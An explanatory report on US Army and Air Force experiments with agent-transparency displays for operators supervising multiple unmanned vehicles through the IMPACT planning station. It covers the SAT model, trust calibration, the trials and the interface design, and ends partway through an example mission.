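# Agent transparency experiments with the IMPACT multi-unmanned-vehicle planning testbed

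## Why an operator needs to see a planning agent's reasoning

Agent transparency is the extent to which a display shows a person what software proposes, the reasons for the proposal, and the expected result. From 2014 onward, US Army researchers studied it with an interface adapted from IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a control station that the US Air Force built with the other services. One operator at the station directs several unmanned vehicles, or UxVs (the x stands for air, ground or surface), while software proposes plans. The researchers varied how much the display showed about those plans and measured how well people decided whether to accept or reject them.

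Suppose, as a typical case, that a man has gone missing in fog on a military base and the commander wants him found. The planning agent, the software that proposes plans, recommends Plan A: send Hawk, the fastest aircraft available, and Panther, a ground vehicle. Plan B, its second-ranked option, uses other vehicles. A few minutes earlier, a patrol texted the operator that the base road is closed, but the agent has no access to that message. The operator must accept Plan A or override it, and nobody is searching in the meantime. The incident is fictional, but the vehicles and the agent's explanations below follow samples from the Army experiments, reproduced in Bhaskara's (2017) review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

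Accepting Plan A without reading it is a mistake if the plan depends on the road. Overriding it based on the message alone could also be a mistake. If the agent picked Panther because it searches well in fog, Panther might still do better than anything in Plan B, even if it takes another route and arrives late. The operator knows that something has changed, but needs to know why the agent chose Panther to judge whether the change matters.

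### Supervisory control and its failures

Human factors researchers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person monitors an agent's actions, receives feedback and tells it what to do next, without steering each vehicle by hand. It appeals to armed forces because one person can look after many vehicles. In IMPACT, the operator does this partly by calling plays, which are named high-level commands whose details the software fills in.

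As software takes over more of the work, the operator has more of it to monitor and must divide attention among vehicles with different limits and abilities. Bhaskara lists losing track of the situation, complacency and the decay of old skills as known dangers for the operator. The operator also cannot hand over the responsibility. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review from the Army research programme, points out that the human is usually the final authority in military systems.

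An operator can make two opposite errors with an aid that is sometimes wrong. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) call them misuse and disuse, terms they take from the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley, in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, the Army Research Laboratory report that laid the groundwork for the experiments. Misuse is accepting bad advice, which includes missing a problem because the automation raised no alert and following the automation despite signs that it is wrong. Disuse is ignoring good advice, and its most likely cause is a history of false alarms.

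Operators can misuse automation even when it helps them. RoboLeader, an Army agent that acted as an intermediary between an operator and a team of robots, lowered operators' perceived workload and improved their performance in several studies. But operators became complacent when it ran at a high level of autonomy, and a complacent operator is unlikely to catch the occasional bad plan.

Chen and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by whether the automation is right and how the operator responds. They name most of these outcomes with terms from signal detection theory, a framework for scoring how well an observer tells a signal from noise. The signal here is a correct recommendation, so accepting one counts as a hit.

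| The agent's recommendation | What the operator does | Outcome | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Hit |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses well | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses badly | Error | None |

(Chen and colleagues also call a correct rejection "proper disuse".) The last outcome cannot occur when the operator chooses between two plans and one of them is right.

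### Trust calibration

Too much trust in a system leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Trust calibration, an idea from the trust researchers Lee and See, is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. On this view, an operator should trust an agent in proportion to its reliability.

An operator who matches their reliance to an agent's average reliability can still make worse decisions than one who accepts every recommendation. Suppose the agent's first choice is right 80% of the time and its second choice is right the rest of the time. An operator who accepts every recommendation decides correctly 80% of the time, with perfect proper use but no correct rejections. An operator who knows the agent's reliability and accepts 80% of its recommendations at random decides correctly only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for good plans accepted, plus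 0.2 × 0.2 for bad plans rejected). To beat blind acceptance, an operator has to tell good recommendations from bad ones case by case, which takes information about the plan at hand and not just the agent's overall reliability.

This is why Chen and colleagues want a transparent interface to produce high rates of both proper use and correct rejection. They also warn against assuming that transparency should make people trust the agent more. An operator who can see that a plan rests on an old weather report should trust that plan less. A higher score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a display works, since the score could just as easily have risen because the extra text and graphics looked impressive.

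### From situation awareness to the SAT model

Chen and colleagues based their decisions about what the display should contain on a theory of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of the state of a changing environment, and it has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements, such as aircraft, mountains or a warning light. Comprehension is understanding what the elements mean together, such as when three enemy aircraft flying close together in a particular place suggest a particular objective. Projection is anticipating what will happen next, such as how likely those aircraft are to attack. The levels build on each other, since a pilot who has not noticed the aircraft cannot predict what they will do.

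An operator who supervises a planning agent also needs to be aware of the agent itself. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model describes what the display should show about the agent. Each level of the model corresponds to one of Endsley's levels of situation awareness and answers a question the operator might ask.

Level 1 gives the agent's current state, the goal the mission has set for it, and the action it proposes. In the search for the missing man, these include the objective, the choice of Hawk and Panther, and their routes on the map.

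Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints behind its plan, such as fuel, terrain, sensors or weather. For Plan A, the display might state that Hawk is the fastest aircraft, that Panther can avoid pedestrians, and that both suit a search in poor visibility. The operator can then see that the closed road doesn't affect the reasons for choosing Panther, so a detour may be acceptable if the delay is short. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a related case, in which an agent reports that its plan satisfies constraints x, y and z. The operator knows from an intelligence report that z is irrelevant and tells the agent to drop it. Without the explanation, the operator might never have found out that z was distorting the plan.

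Level 3, the projection, covers what the operator should expect to happen, including predicted consequences and the chances of success or failure. Here the display might state that Hawk will arrive first and that Panther will move quickly along the base road. An operator who has read the patrol's message can see at once that the prediction about Panther is false.

The levels also draw on the Beliefs, Desires, Intentions framework, which computer scientists use to describe an agent by the information it holds, the goals it could pursue and the goals it has committed to. Another influence is Lee and See's account of trust in automation, in which trust depends on the automation's purpose, the process by which it works and its performance. Lee later proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

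Unlike the levels in Endsley's theory, those in the SAT model need not be cumulative. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time might decide well enough from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. An experiment that always adds the levels in order cannot test this, because no participant sees the projected outcome (Level 3) without the reasoning (Level 2).

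### Where uncertainty enters

The 2014 model includes uncertainty in Level 3, as a property of the agent's predictions. Later work also treated it as a separate addition, labeled U. In the Army samples, a statement of uncertainty gives both what the agent cannot determine and what it assumes instead. For example, the agent cannot determine how long the search will take, and it assumes that the man will be found quickly. The assumption may matter more than the stated uncertainty, because if the search takes longer, an aircraft chosen for its speed may run short of fuel.

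It was harder to decide how to show uncertainty than whether to show it. Chen and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the best method was far from clear. People misjudge probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the scale changes their impression. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold jump. In one set of studies, people who had to assess probabilities made worse bets on basketball games than people who worked with verbal cues. In an air traffic control task, a graphic showing the spread of possible error worked better than a single probability figure, even when the figure came with the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path to the graphic did not significantly improve accuracy. The review recommended using ranges and graphics rather than bare numbers, expressing outcomes as chances of success,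 and training the people who would read the displays.

The effect of disclosing uncertainty on trust is also debatable. The 2014 reasoning implies that an operator who learns the agent is unsure should trust it less. According to the 2018 review, the operator can instead trust it more, because an agent that flags its doubtful cases gives people grounds to believe it when it raises no flag. Both can be true if the operator trusts a particular plan less but trusts the agent's reports more. A questionnaire that measures only "trust in the agent" would not distinguish these two kinds of trust.

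### The expected price

Chen and colleagues expected workload to grow with each addition to the display, because the operator would have more to look at and process. They also noted that the additions could reduce workload, since the agent would calculate the odds of success for the operator and a well-integrated graphic could replace several searches through menus.

Earlier experiments had given some support to the expectation that transparency would increase workload and slow decisions. *Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* (Helldin, Ohlander and colleagues, 2014) studied people who identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. When the display showed the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the result, participants classified more targets correctly and trusted the system more, but they also took longer to decide and had a higher workload. Mercado and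 colleagues, who ran the first of the Army experiments, wrote in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) that earlier work had found better performance and better-calibrated trust, but also more workload and longer response times. The evidence was fairly limited. Of the several studies of transparency and trust discussed in the 2018 review, Helldin and colleagues' is the only one for which the review reports both higher workload and longer response times.

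Decision time and strain need to be measured separately, since a person can take longer over a decision without feeling any strain, or decide just as fast and feel harried. How much they matter also depends on the situation. Ten extra seconds matter little when the operator is planning an afternoon patrol but may be too long when a boat is heading for the harbour. For the missing man, a slower decision is worthwhile only if it spares him a worse delay, such as Panther getting stuck at a closed road. The Army team could not tell from theory whether reading the agent's reasoning would take more time and effort than it saved in calculation, so they set out to measure it.

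## 2014–2022: the Air Force control station and its trials with experienced operators

The control station that the Army team adapted came out of the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, a Defense Department programme to get the services' laboratories working together on autonomous systems. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for industry, listed seven projects under the initiative, including one on a ground robot that could choose a new goal in an unanticipated situation and one on unmanned aircraft that fly as wingmen in air combat. The Air Force led Realizing Autonomy via Intelligent Adaptive Hybrid Control, the project that became IMPACT. It ran from fiscal 2014 through fiscal 2016, according to *Fusion Framework* (Rowe, Spriggs and colleagues, 2018), a report on the station's underlying software.

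The Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory and the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command (SPAWAR) shared the testbed. The department was already interested in transparency. Bornstein listed calibrated trust among its goals for autonomy research, and people's ability to understand what a machine teammate is doing among the remaining hard problems.

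The control station shares the name IMPACT with a 2020 model of trust and with Integrated Mission Planning and Airspace Control Tools, an Army aviation planning product. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Army successfully demonstrates IMPACT Mission Planning System* (2024) reports that soldiers tried out the planning product at a large exercise in California.

### What Fusion does

IMPACT runs on Fusion, a software framework that the Air Force Research Laboratory built for research on people who work with autonomous systems. The motive, according to Rowe and colleagues, was that much military automation had disappointed, mainly because it adapted poorly to real operations and less because of its underlying capabilities. Operators often reject such systems because they can't follow the reasoning, can't steer the system when it reaches the limits of its competence, or don't know how it will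 behave when the stakes are high. Rowe and colleagues call the missing qualities observability, directability and predictability.

In the SAT model, Level 2 (the agent's reasoning) covers observability, and Level 3 (its projection of outcomes) covers predictability. The model describes what a display should show but not what the operator should be able to change, so it does not cover directability. The play interfaces in IMPACT exist largely to provide directability.

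Fusion connects separate programs, including vehicle simulations, agents that allocate tasks, route planners, speech recognisers and chat systems, but does no planning itself. Each program posts its messages to a shared hub and subscribes to the messages it needs from the others, so a laboratory can attach a new agent or display without rewriting the rest. Developers can also replace parts of the interface easily. For instance, a project can substitute its own vehicle symbol throughout the station with one line of code.

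All of these programs look like one system to the operator, who sets a goal and approves a plan while the deliberation appears to happen inside Fusion. Rowe and colleagues consider this an advantage and report that every participant in an initial evaluation responded positively to it. A possible drawback is that an operator who dislikes a plan can't necessarily tell whether the agent picked the wrong vehicle or the route planner found a poor path, and those faults call for different corrections.

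Fusion also saves every click and keystroke to a log file, from which experimenters can work out how quickly and accurately an operator responded to a request. Its designers set out to record the state of the whole system as well, about 30 times a second, so that people could replay a mission. An analyst could stop the replay at any point, take over and try a different course of action.

Rowe and colleagues hoped that this feature, which they call retrospection, would give operators and analysts more insight into the software's reasoning. They worried about the "black box" effect, a form of disuse in which an operator rejects a recommendation only because it is unexpected and unexplained. They report no test of retrospection, which seems better suited to training or post-mission analysis than to a decision someone has to make in the next minute.

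### One play, from call to execution

In IMPACT's simulated mission, the operator defends a military base. The vehicles patrol until something happens, such as a suspicious boat appearing, and the operator then pulls one or more of them off patrol to deal with it. Some jobs recur, such as checking the ammunition dump every 30 minutes.

If the commander sends a chat message asking for a look at a particular building, the operator calls a play by giving only its type (air surveillance) and its location (the building). Fusion passes the request to an intelligent agent, which recommends an aircraft based on factors such as estimated travel time, fuel use and environmental conditions. A separate cooperative control algorithm then computes the quickest route to the building that respects constraints such as no-fly zones.

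The operator receives the plan as a proposal. The map shows the route as a dashed line while the play is under development and as a solid line once it is under way. The operator can accept the proposal by clicking a checkmark or saying "Confirm", and the simulated aircraft then leaves its patrol. Another program monitors the play and alerts the operator if something goes wrong, for example if the aircraft will not arrive on time.

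The operator can edit the plan instead of accepting it, for example by specifying an electro-optical sensor, asking the software to optimise for low impact, or changing the aircraft's holding pattern to a figure of eight. Operators can also make such changes to a play that is already running.

Editing matters most when the operator has information that the agent lacks. In the search for the missing man, the operator had to accept Plan A or override it. An IMPACT operator can also correct the agent's information. If fog has come down, the operator can enter the poor visibility, and the agent may then choose a different vehicle or sensor. Directability depends partly on observability here, because the operator must first realise that the agent hasn't accounted for the fog, which is easier if the display lists the conditions the agent considered.

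An operator who calls a play with two pieces of information delegates almost everything to the software. At the other extreme, the operator can steer a vehicle by keyboard and mouse, or build a play from scratch with little help. In between, the operator decides some of the details and leaves the rest to the software. This flexibility makes trust harder to measure, because an operator who specifies the vehicle may distrust the agent's choice, or may know something useful and be working with the agent as its designers intended.

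### The four monitors

The operator sits in front of four monitors. The top centre one shows a map of the base with every vehicle and its route. Each play has its own colour, which all its vehicles share. The shape of a symbol shows the type of vehicle: a plane for aircraft, a wheeled rectangle for ground vehicles and a finned pentagon for surface vessels.

The lower centre monitor is the "sandbox", where the operator calls plays, edits them and follows the chat. It has its own copy of the map, so a half-finished plan never covers the picture of what the vehicles are doing. The left monitor holds reference information about the mission, and the right one shows video from the vehicles' sensors.

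A separate sensor operator interprets the video and reports by chat or radio, leaving the IMPACT operator free to manage the vehicles. As a result, much of the news about the mission reaches the IMPACT operator as text from other people. The software doesn't necessarily have that news, as with the patrol's message about the closed road.

### The six-vehicle trial

The Air Force team ran two trials of the station with people who had flown unmanned aircraft or guarded bases. The trials differed in nearly every respect.

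| | Six-vehicle trial | Twelve-vehicle trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 volunteers, 6 in the analysis | 8 volunteers |
| Vehicles | 3 air, 2 ground, 1 surface | 4 air, 4 ground, 4 surface |
| Plays | 13 | 25, plus two types of patrol |
| Training | About an hour | A full day, with a refresher on the second day |
| Missions | One of 20 minutes | Four of 60 minutes, two of them on IMPACT |
| Comparison | None | A baseline station without plays |

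In the six-vehicle trial, three of the seven volunteers had flown unmanned aircraft such as the Predator and the Global Hawk. The other four were serving in the Air Force security forces and had defended bases in countries including Afghanistan and Iraq. One volunteer ran out of time, so the analysis covered the other six.

During training, the experimenters asked the volunteers by chat to call particular plays, add constraints and edit plays that were already running. A volunteer who made a mistake got feedback and tried again until he succeeded. Everyone who went on to the mission had therefore shown that he could change a plan, but knowing when to change one is a different skill and harder to train in an hour.

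The mission began with an aircraft investigating a suspicious boat while the other vehicles patrolled on high alert. The volunteers then received chat messages about events and called whichever plays they thought best, about five each. The team recorded how long each call took and whether the volunteer completed it, then collected opinions with questionnaires and an interview.

The volunteers could use a mouse, a touchscreen or speech, and they used the mouse far more than the others. Much of their feedback on touch and speech concerned unreliable controls. The touchscreen sometimes needed three presses to register one, and nobody completed a play with it correctly. The speech recogniser got about 22% of words wrong even when the speaker kept to the approved phrases. Such problems make response times hard to interpret, because the times can include the effort of getting a command to register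 as well as thinking about the plan.

These measures can show that an experienced person can learn to call plays in about an hour. But completion rates and times are weak evidence of understanding, because a volunteer could complete every play without knowing why the agent had picked one aircraft over another.

### The twelve-vehicle trial

For the next trial, the team doubled the number of vehicles, armed some of them and added displays, some of which gave the operator more insight into why the software had generated a particular plan. The team also compared IMPACT with a state-of-the-art baseline station that had neither play-based interfaces nor speech control.

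Six of the eight volunteers had piloted unmanned aircraft, one had been a Predator and Reaper sensor operator, and one was an expert in base defence. Their average age was 43.6. Each did two one-hour missions of varying complexity on each station. The team grouped the missions by station and balanced the order across volunteers so that practice would not favour either station.

Operators did better with IMPACT on several measures of mission performance. They needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to execute plays and rated it as more usable. In their overview of the project, *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) concluded that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles in base defence.

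That is good evidence for the station as a whole but much weaker evidence about operators' understanding of the planner, because the two stations differed in many ways at once. IMPACT had plays and speech control as well as displays that explained the software's choices, and any of these could have produced the advantage. An operator can also save clicks by accepting whatever the agent proposes. To isolate the effect of explanation, an experiment has to keep the agent and its recommendations the same and change only what the display shows about them. The Army researchers did this with their adapted interface and simulated agent.

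The trials were also small. Eight people are enough to detect a large and consistent difference, such as a big saving in clicks, especially when each person uses both stations, but they are far too few to show how often operators make an uncommon but serious mistake. If none of the eight had accepted a bad plan, the share of all such operators who would accept one in the same missions could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31). For the six people in the smaller trial, the figure would be 39%. Some volunteers may also have been generous with their usability ratings because the Air Force was testing its own station.

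### How operators gave orders and asked questions

The twelve-vehicle trial also gives some idea of how much time an operator has to read an explanation. The eight volunteers made 388 play calls in 16 hours of IMPACT missions, about one every two and a half minutes. Meanwhile, they had to follow the chat and radio, monitor the plays already running and answer the commander's questions. A paragraph of reasoning beside each recommendation would compete with these tasks for the operator's attention.

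Operators called 385 of the 388 plays with the mouse, three by speech and none by touch. Most liked a menu that opened on the map when they selected a place or a vehicle and listed only the plays relevant to it. Someone who selected a boat, for example, would see no plays for ground vehicles. Seven of the eight operators used this menu at least once.

The commander occasionally asked the operator questions, such as how long it would take to get a show of force in place at Gate 3. The operator could then ask the station a related question by voice, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest, and get an answer in speech and text. Operators got most of the information for their replies to the commander by voice, even though the speech recogniser still misheard about 23% of the words in approved phrases. Several said they found it useful to question the software this way.

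Voice queries may provide transparency with less reading than a display that explains everything, because the operator gets one fact when it is needed. But the operator has to know what to ask. Someone who does not suspect that the agent has misjudged the travel time will not ask about it, but might notice the error on a standing display. The trial does not show which works better, because every operator had voice queries throughout the IMPACT missions. The queries may also have been popular partly because they were the most efficient way to answer most of the commander's questions.

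The three spoken play calls took more than 14 minutes on average to complete, because two operators did not confirm theirs straight away. They left the play's window open, went on to other plays and closed it much later. In the six-vehicle trial, by contrast, operators who called plays by voice had always followed up by clicking the checkmark.

The two operators may have believed that the spoken command was enough to start the play, or they may have been busy and forgotten. Either way, a recommendation went unanswered while the mission continued. The outcomes that Chen and colleagues list (proper use, misuse, disuse and so on) assume that the operator responds to each recommendation. But an operator with a dozen vehicles and a steady stream of events can fail to respond, and the effect on the mission may be the same as rejecting a good plan. Three calls are too few to say how common this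 would be, but they suggest that a station should make it obvious whether a plan is a proposal or an order that the vehicles are already carrying out.

### Displays for following and comparing plans

A plan that was sound when the operator accepted it can still fail later, for instance because a vehicle falls behind schedule. The software can monitor for such deviations, but the operator has to understand the alert to decide whether it matters. This is difficult because the relevant quantities differ in units, normal range and importance. Being five minutes late may be harmless on a patrol but disastrous when a vehicle is supposed to block a gate.

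In *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status*, Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2015) compared a pie chart with a bar chart for showing plan status. Twelve participants used both charts to answer four types of question about the quantities shown, and the number of quantities varied. Participants found the state and priority of the quantities faster with the bar chart, and they preferred it. This may be partly because people generally judge lengths more accurately than angles.

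The study supports using bar charts for a status display. It measured how fast people could look up information, which they need to do before deciding whether to intervene. But they can read correctly that a vehicle is late and still make the wrong decision about it.

Operators also have to compare plans before they accept one. If an agent offers several plans, the operator doesn't have to imagine the alternatives and can see, for example, that the fastest plan uses twice as much fuel as the next one. In a later study of displays for comparing an agent's proposed courses of action, several options worked better than one, and participants chose significantly faster from four options than from eight. Their preferences were split, partly because they had different strategies for choosing and different views on how comprehensive an agent should be.

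The same study found that listing the factors an agent had considered did not explain its reasoning precisely enough. For example, a display stating that the agent considered time, fuel and weather does not show whether the weather changed the recommendation, or whether the agent would have chosen another aircraft if fuel had counted for more. An operator who wants to correct the agent needs to know these things, because entering new weather data is pointless if the weather had no influence on the choice.

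### The Task Manager and the autonomous teammate

The Air Force team added a Task Manager to the station because an operator who follows every plan may still lose track of the tasks the plans are for. In the twelve-vehicle trial, it used checklists for particular events to list the tasks that followed from each chat message, and the operator could call the relevant play from the list. Three of the eight operators called plays this way, and two of those three used this method more than any other.

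The team later redesigned the Task Manager for missions with more than one operator. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes a version that showed each task as an icon inside a circle. The icon's row indicated the task's priority, and the style of the circle's outline showed whether the task belonged to the operator, a teammate or both. Clicking an icon opened a window with the original chat message and the task's age and subtasks.

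Twenty-four people used this version in base defence missions. Half worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one, and each member of a pair had their own vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the Task Manager an average of 4.46 for how well it prioritised tasks and 4.42 for making clear which steps they had to take. The lowest average, 4.04, was for how intuitive the icons were.

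These scores are high, but the participants' complaints are more informative. They wanted to see the status of each task without opening a window, which plays belonged to which task, and, at a glance, who was responsible for what. The station already contained all this information, but they objected to the effort of getting to it. Operators may therefore not see an explanation in time to use it, even when the station contains it.

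Frost and colleagues redesigned the display in response. They put a bar under each icon, with one section for each subtask that fills in when the subtask is complete. They gave each task a colour and used it for every play that served the task, so that operators could see what a route on the map was for. This shows the goal of a plan, which is part of Level 1 of the SAT model. They also replaced the circles with columns, one for each person or agent. The operator can hide the teammates' columns, because participants disagreed about whether a teammate's tasks should always be visible but all agreed that they should be able to look them up. Frost and colleagues expected the new version to make operators more effective but had not yet tested it.

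The missions with teammates also tested how to divide the work. In some of the four 30-minute missions the operator supervised the teammate, and in others each had a separate role. Teams with separate roles performed better on every measure and had lower workload. This raises doubts about supervisory control, the arrangement IMPACT began with, because it suggests that directing a capable teammate can do more harm than good.

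Teams with an autonomous teammate performed about as well as teams of two people, but participants rated the human teammate higher on trust and reliability. The human teams also communicated more, so participants may have trusted the machine less because they heard less from it. If the autonomous teammate really was as reliable as the human one, participants' trust was poorly calibrated, and a more transparent teammate might correct that. Whether it was as reliable is hard to judge with 12 people in each group. An experiment of that size has a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of roughly 1.2 standard deviations, so the autonomous teams could have been noticeably worse without the difference reaching statistical significance.

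## 2014–2016: turning the transparency model into a display and a decision task

The Army researchers needed a display on which they could add or remove explanations without changing anything else, and a task in which every choice had a right answer. In the April 2014 report that introduced the SAT model, Chen and colleagues had already worked out what each of the model's three levels would mean on an IMPACT screen.

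### The 2014 plan for the display

At Level 1, Chen and colleagues wanted the screen to show the state of the whole system (maps, sensor feeds, weather reports, alerts and threat conditions), the health of each vehicle, the goal of the current play, each vehicle's part in it and its basic route. An operator can use this information to check the agent's work. If the agent proposes a small boat and the latest weather report shows a gale, the operator has grounds to doubt the plan even without knowing how the agent chose it. Chen and colleagues also wanted readings shown against their limits, such as the fuel left out of a full tank, so that the operator would not have to remember what counts as low.

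Level 2 covered the constraints behind the plan, including each vehicle's speed, range, sensors and radio delays, the available fuel, and the conditions in the area. Chen and colleagues objected to putting such figures only in drill-down menus, because a menu disappears when the operator moves off it, so the operator has to remember the values. They preferred an idea from the designers Kilgore and Voshell, who varied the size and opacity of the vehicle icons. In one version, a larger icon meant the vehicle could reach the target sooner, and a more solid icon meant it suited the task better. An operator who wondered why the agent had passed over the nearest vehicle would see a large but faint icon, meaning the vehicle was close but poorly suited to the task.

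Kilgore and Voshell also designed a fuel display. A grid of blocks represents a full tank, each plan's share of the fuel has its own colour, and a bright red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. The operator can see whether a new plan would take the vehicle below that line.

For Level 3, Chen and colleagues wanted the display to show the time needed to complete the play, the automation's limitations and the probability of success. They suggested a timeline with a row for each vehicle, which would also show when each vehicle was free for other work.

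The boundaries between the levels are loose. Available fuel counts as vehicle health at Level 1 and as a resource at Level 2, and a vehicle's past performance appears in the report's general lists for both Level 2 and Level 3. Another example is the proposed display for a lost radio link. A red X would mark where the link failed, and lines on the map would show where the vehicle had been going, where it is programmed to go while out of contact, and where it will go once the link returns. Chen and colleagues put all of this under Level 2, although the X describes the current state and the last line is a projection. Two laboratories could therefore both test "Level 2" with quite different displays.

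### Advice on showing uncertainty

The 2014 report's advice to use ranges and graphics, and to state the chance of success, is based on research into how people misread risk. The advice to state the chance of success rather than failure comes largely from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk. People tend to gamble when they see a choice in terms of losses, risking a larger loss later to avoid a certain one now, and to be cautious when they see the same choice in terms of gains. An operator who reads that a plan has a 30% chance of failing to find a missing man may choose differently from one who reads that it has a 70% chance of finding him. Graphics made decisions more accurate in several experiments but did not remove this bias.

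Restating probabilities as frequencies may not help either. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people reasoned better with frequencies ("seven times in ten") than with probabilities, but Griffin and Buehler found that the usual illusions persisted with frequencies.

For IMPACT, Chen and colleagues proposed listing the factors behind the plan, each coloured to show how reliable the information on it was. Rovira and colleagues had tested a similar code with a scheduling aid, using green for a fully reliable source, yellow for a partly reliable one and red for one that had deteriorated. When the task was demanding, performance suffered less among participants who had the code than among those who had only the aid. Chen and colleagues also suggested drawing wide margins around a vehicle's projected path if the vehicle might not be able to keep to it.

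They had reservations about a more ambitious design, a single icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. The icon had too many possible combinations to remember, and two versions could look nearly identical but mean different things.

A designer who followed all of this advice would also run out of visual codes. Kilgore and Voshell's icons use opacity to show a vehicle's fitness for the task. But in the same report, the plans for a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad list opacity and size among the possible signs of uncertainty. A faint icon cannot safely mean both that a vehicle is unsuitable and that the agent is unsure about it. In the first experimental interface, a faint icon meant that the agent was unsure.

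### The first experimental interface

The team adapted its interface from IMPACT and Fusion, then simplified it for people without military experience because the participants came from a university (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019, *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*).

The left side of the display showed general mission information, including alerts, which was the same for both plans. The right side showed what the agent disclosed about Plan A and Plan B, which depended on the transparency level. The researchers could therefore change the agent's explanation without changing the mission information.

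At Level 1, the operator saw the basic plan without the reason for it. Bhaskara gives the sample text "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The display also included a map, which the 2014 report treats as a common way to show Level 1 information such as routes. Participants hardly used the map, and Cha and colleagues later described it as wasted space.

Level 2 added a text box listing the factors that influenced the recommendation, such as speed, sensor coverage, the vehicles' capabilities and the environment. It also added a pie chart for each plan, called a "sprocket", in which the width of each wedge showed how much weight the agent gave to speed, coverage or capability.

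The Air Force team had adapted a similar pie chart from the Visual Thinking Sprocket, a design in a 2011 dissertation by M. J. Findler. Behymer and colleagues found that this pie chart was slower to read than a bar chart. Participants took longest on questions that asked them to compare the priority of two factors, which is a concern for the Army's use of the design because the sprocket's wedges are meant to show that comparison. However, participants answered 97% of questions correctly across both charts, and they rated the charts equally when they showed only three factors.

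The layout was probably a bigger problem. The two sprockets sat one above the other, so an operator comparing the plans had to remember the first while studying the second.

Level 3 showed uncertainty in three ways. The relevant wedge of the sprocket and the vehicle's icon became translucent, and a bullet point gave the reason, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Cha and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Finger and Bisantz that supports using faded graphics. Participants judged whether an icon represented something friendly or hostile, and those who saw only a degraded icon did better than those who also saw a probability. But because the Army team added all three signs together, a test of this interface cannot show which one people used.

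| SAT level | The 2014 plan for IMPACT | The first experimental interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goal and proposed action | System status, vehicle health, goal of the play, each vehicle's role and route | Short statement of the plan, and a map |
| 2: reasoning | Vehicle capabilities, resources and conditions, with icon size for suitability and blocks for fuel | Text box with the agent's reasons, and a sprocket with its priorities |
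| 3: projection | Time to complete the play, limitations and probability of success, with a timeline and reliability colours | Translucent wedge, translucent vehicle icon and a statement of what was uncertain |

The third level of the interface was much narrower than the planned one. Bhaskara describes it only as uncertainty about the agent's recommendation, and Cha and colleagues give the example of a faster aircraft whose advantage is uncertain because of possible wind. From this, an operator could learn which prediction was uncertain, but not how likely the plan was to succeed. The team separated projection from uncertainty when it redesigned the interface for the second experiment.

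### A simulated agent and scripted missions

The agent and the commander in the Army experiments were both simulated. The researchers scripted the missions and decided in advance what the agent would recommend, what reasons it would give and when it would be wrong.

The researchers knew which plan was right in every mission, so they could score each choice without asking an expert to judge it. They could also set how often the agent was wrong and keep its errors the same whether or not it explained itself. Counterbalancing made each set of alerts appear equally often at every level of transparency, so easier alerts could not give one level an advantage.

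The explanations were also unrealistically good. The researchers wrote both the recommendations and the reasons for them, so the two always matched. In the actual IMPACT station, agents and algorithms compute the plans, and software that summarises those computations for the operator may leave out the deciding factor. The Army experiments therefore test the value of accurate explanations, which a real station might have trouble producing.

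The agent also erred only because it lacked some information, never because it weighed the factors badly or misread a sensor. An operator can catch an error caused by missing information by comparing the agent's reasons with the latest messages, but this comparison would not reveal bad reasoning from correct information. Good results in this task would therefore be weak evidence that transparency helps operators catch bad reasoning.

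Participants also had to choose between two finished plans. Unlike an operator at the full station, they could not edit a plan or correct the agent's information. This made the choice easy to score, but it left out directability.

Each planning trial lasted two minutes. Operators in the Air Force's twelve-vehicle trial called plays at about the same pace, but they had more tasks to attend to at once.

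### One mission

The operator has two vehicles in the air, two on the ground and two on the water. Before each mission, the operator monitors their positions and status and receives four intelligence messages, two of which are relevant to the mission. The messages may be patrol reports, updates on the vehicles or messages from the commander. The commander then sends an objective, and the agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as a back-up.

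Suppose that the objective is to search the water around a friendly boat that has stopped answering its radio. (The details here are invented, but the format follows the Army task.) The four messages were:

- A patrol has found a gate closed on the far side of the base.
- One of the ground vehicles is due for maintenance.
- The fog over the harbour is lifting.
- The commander believes that some of the crew may be in the water and wants the whole sector covered, even if this takes longer.

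Plan A sends the fastest aircraft alone. Plan B sends a slower aircraft and a surface vessel, which together can cover more of the sector. The agent does not have the messages about the fog and the crew.

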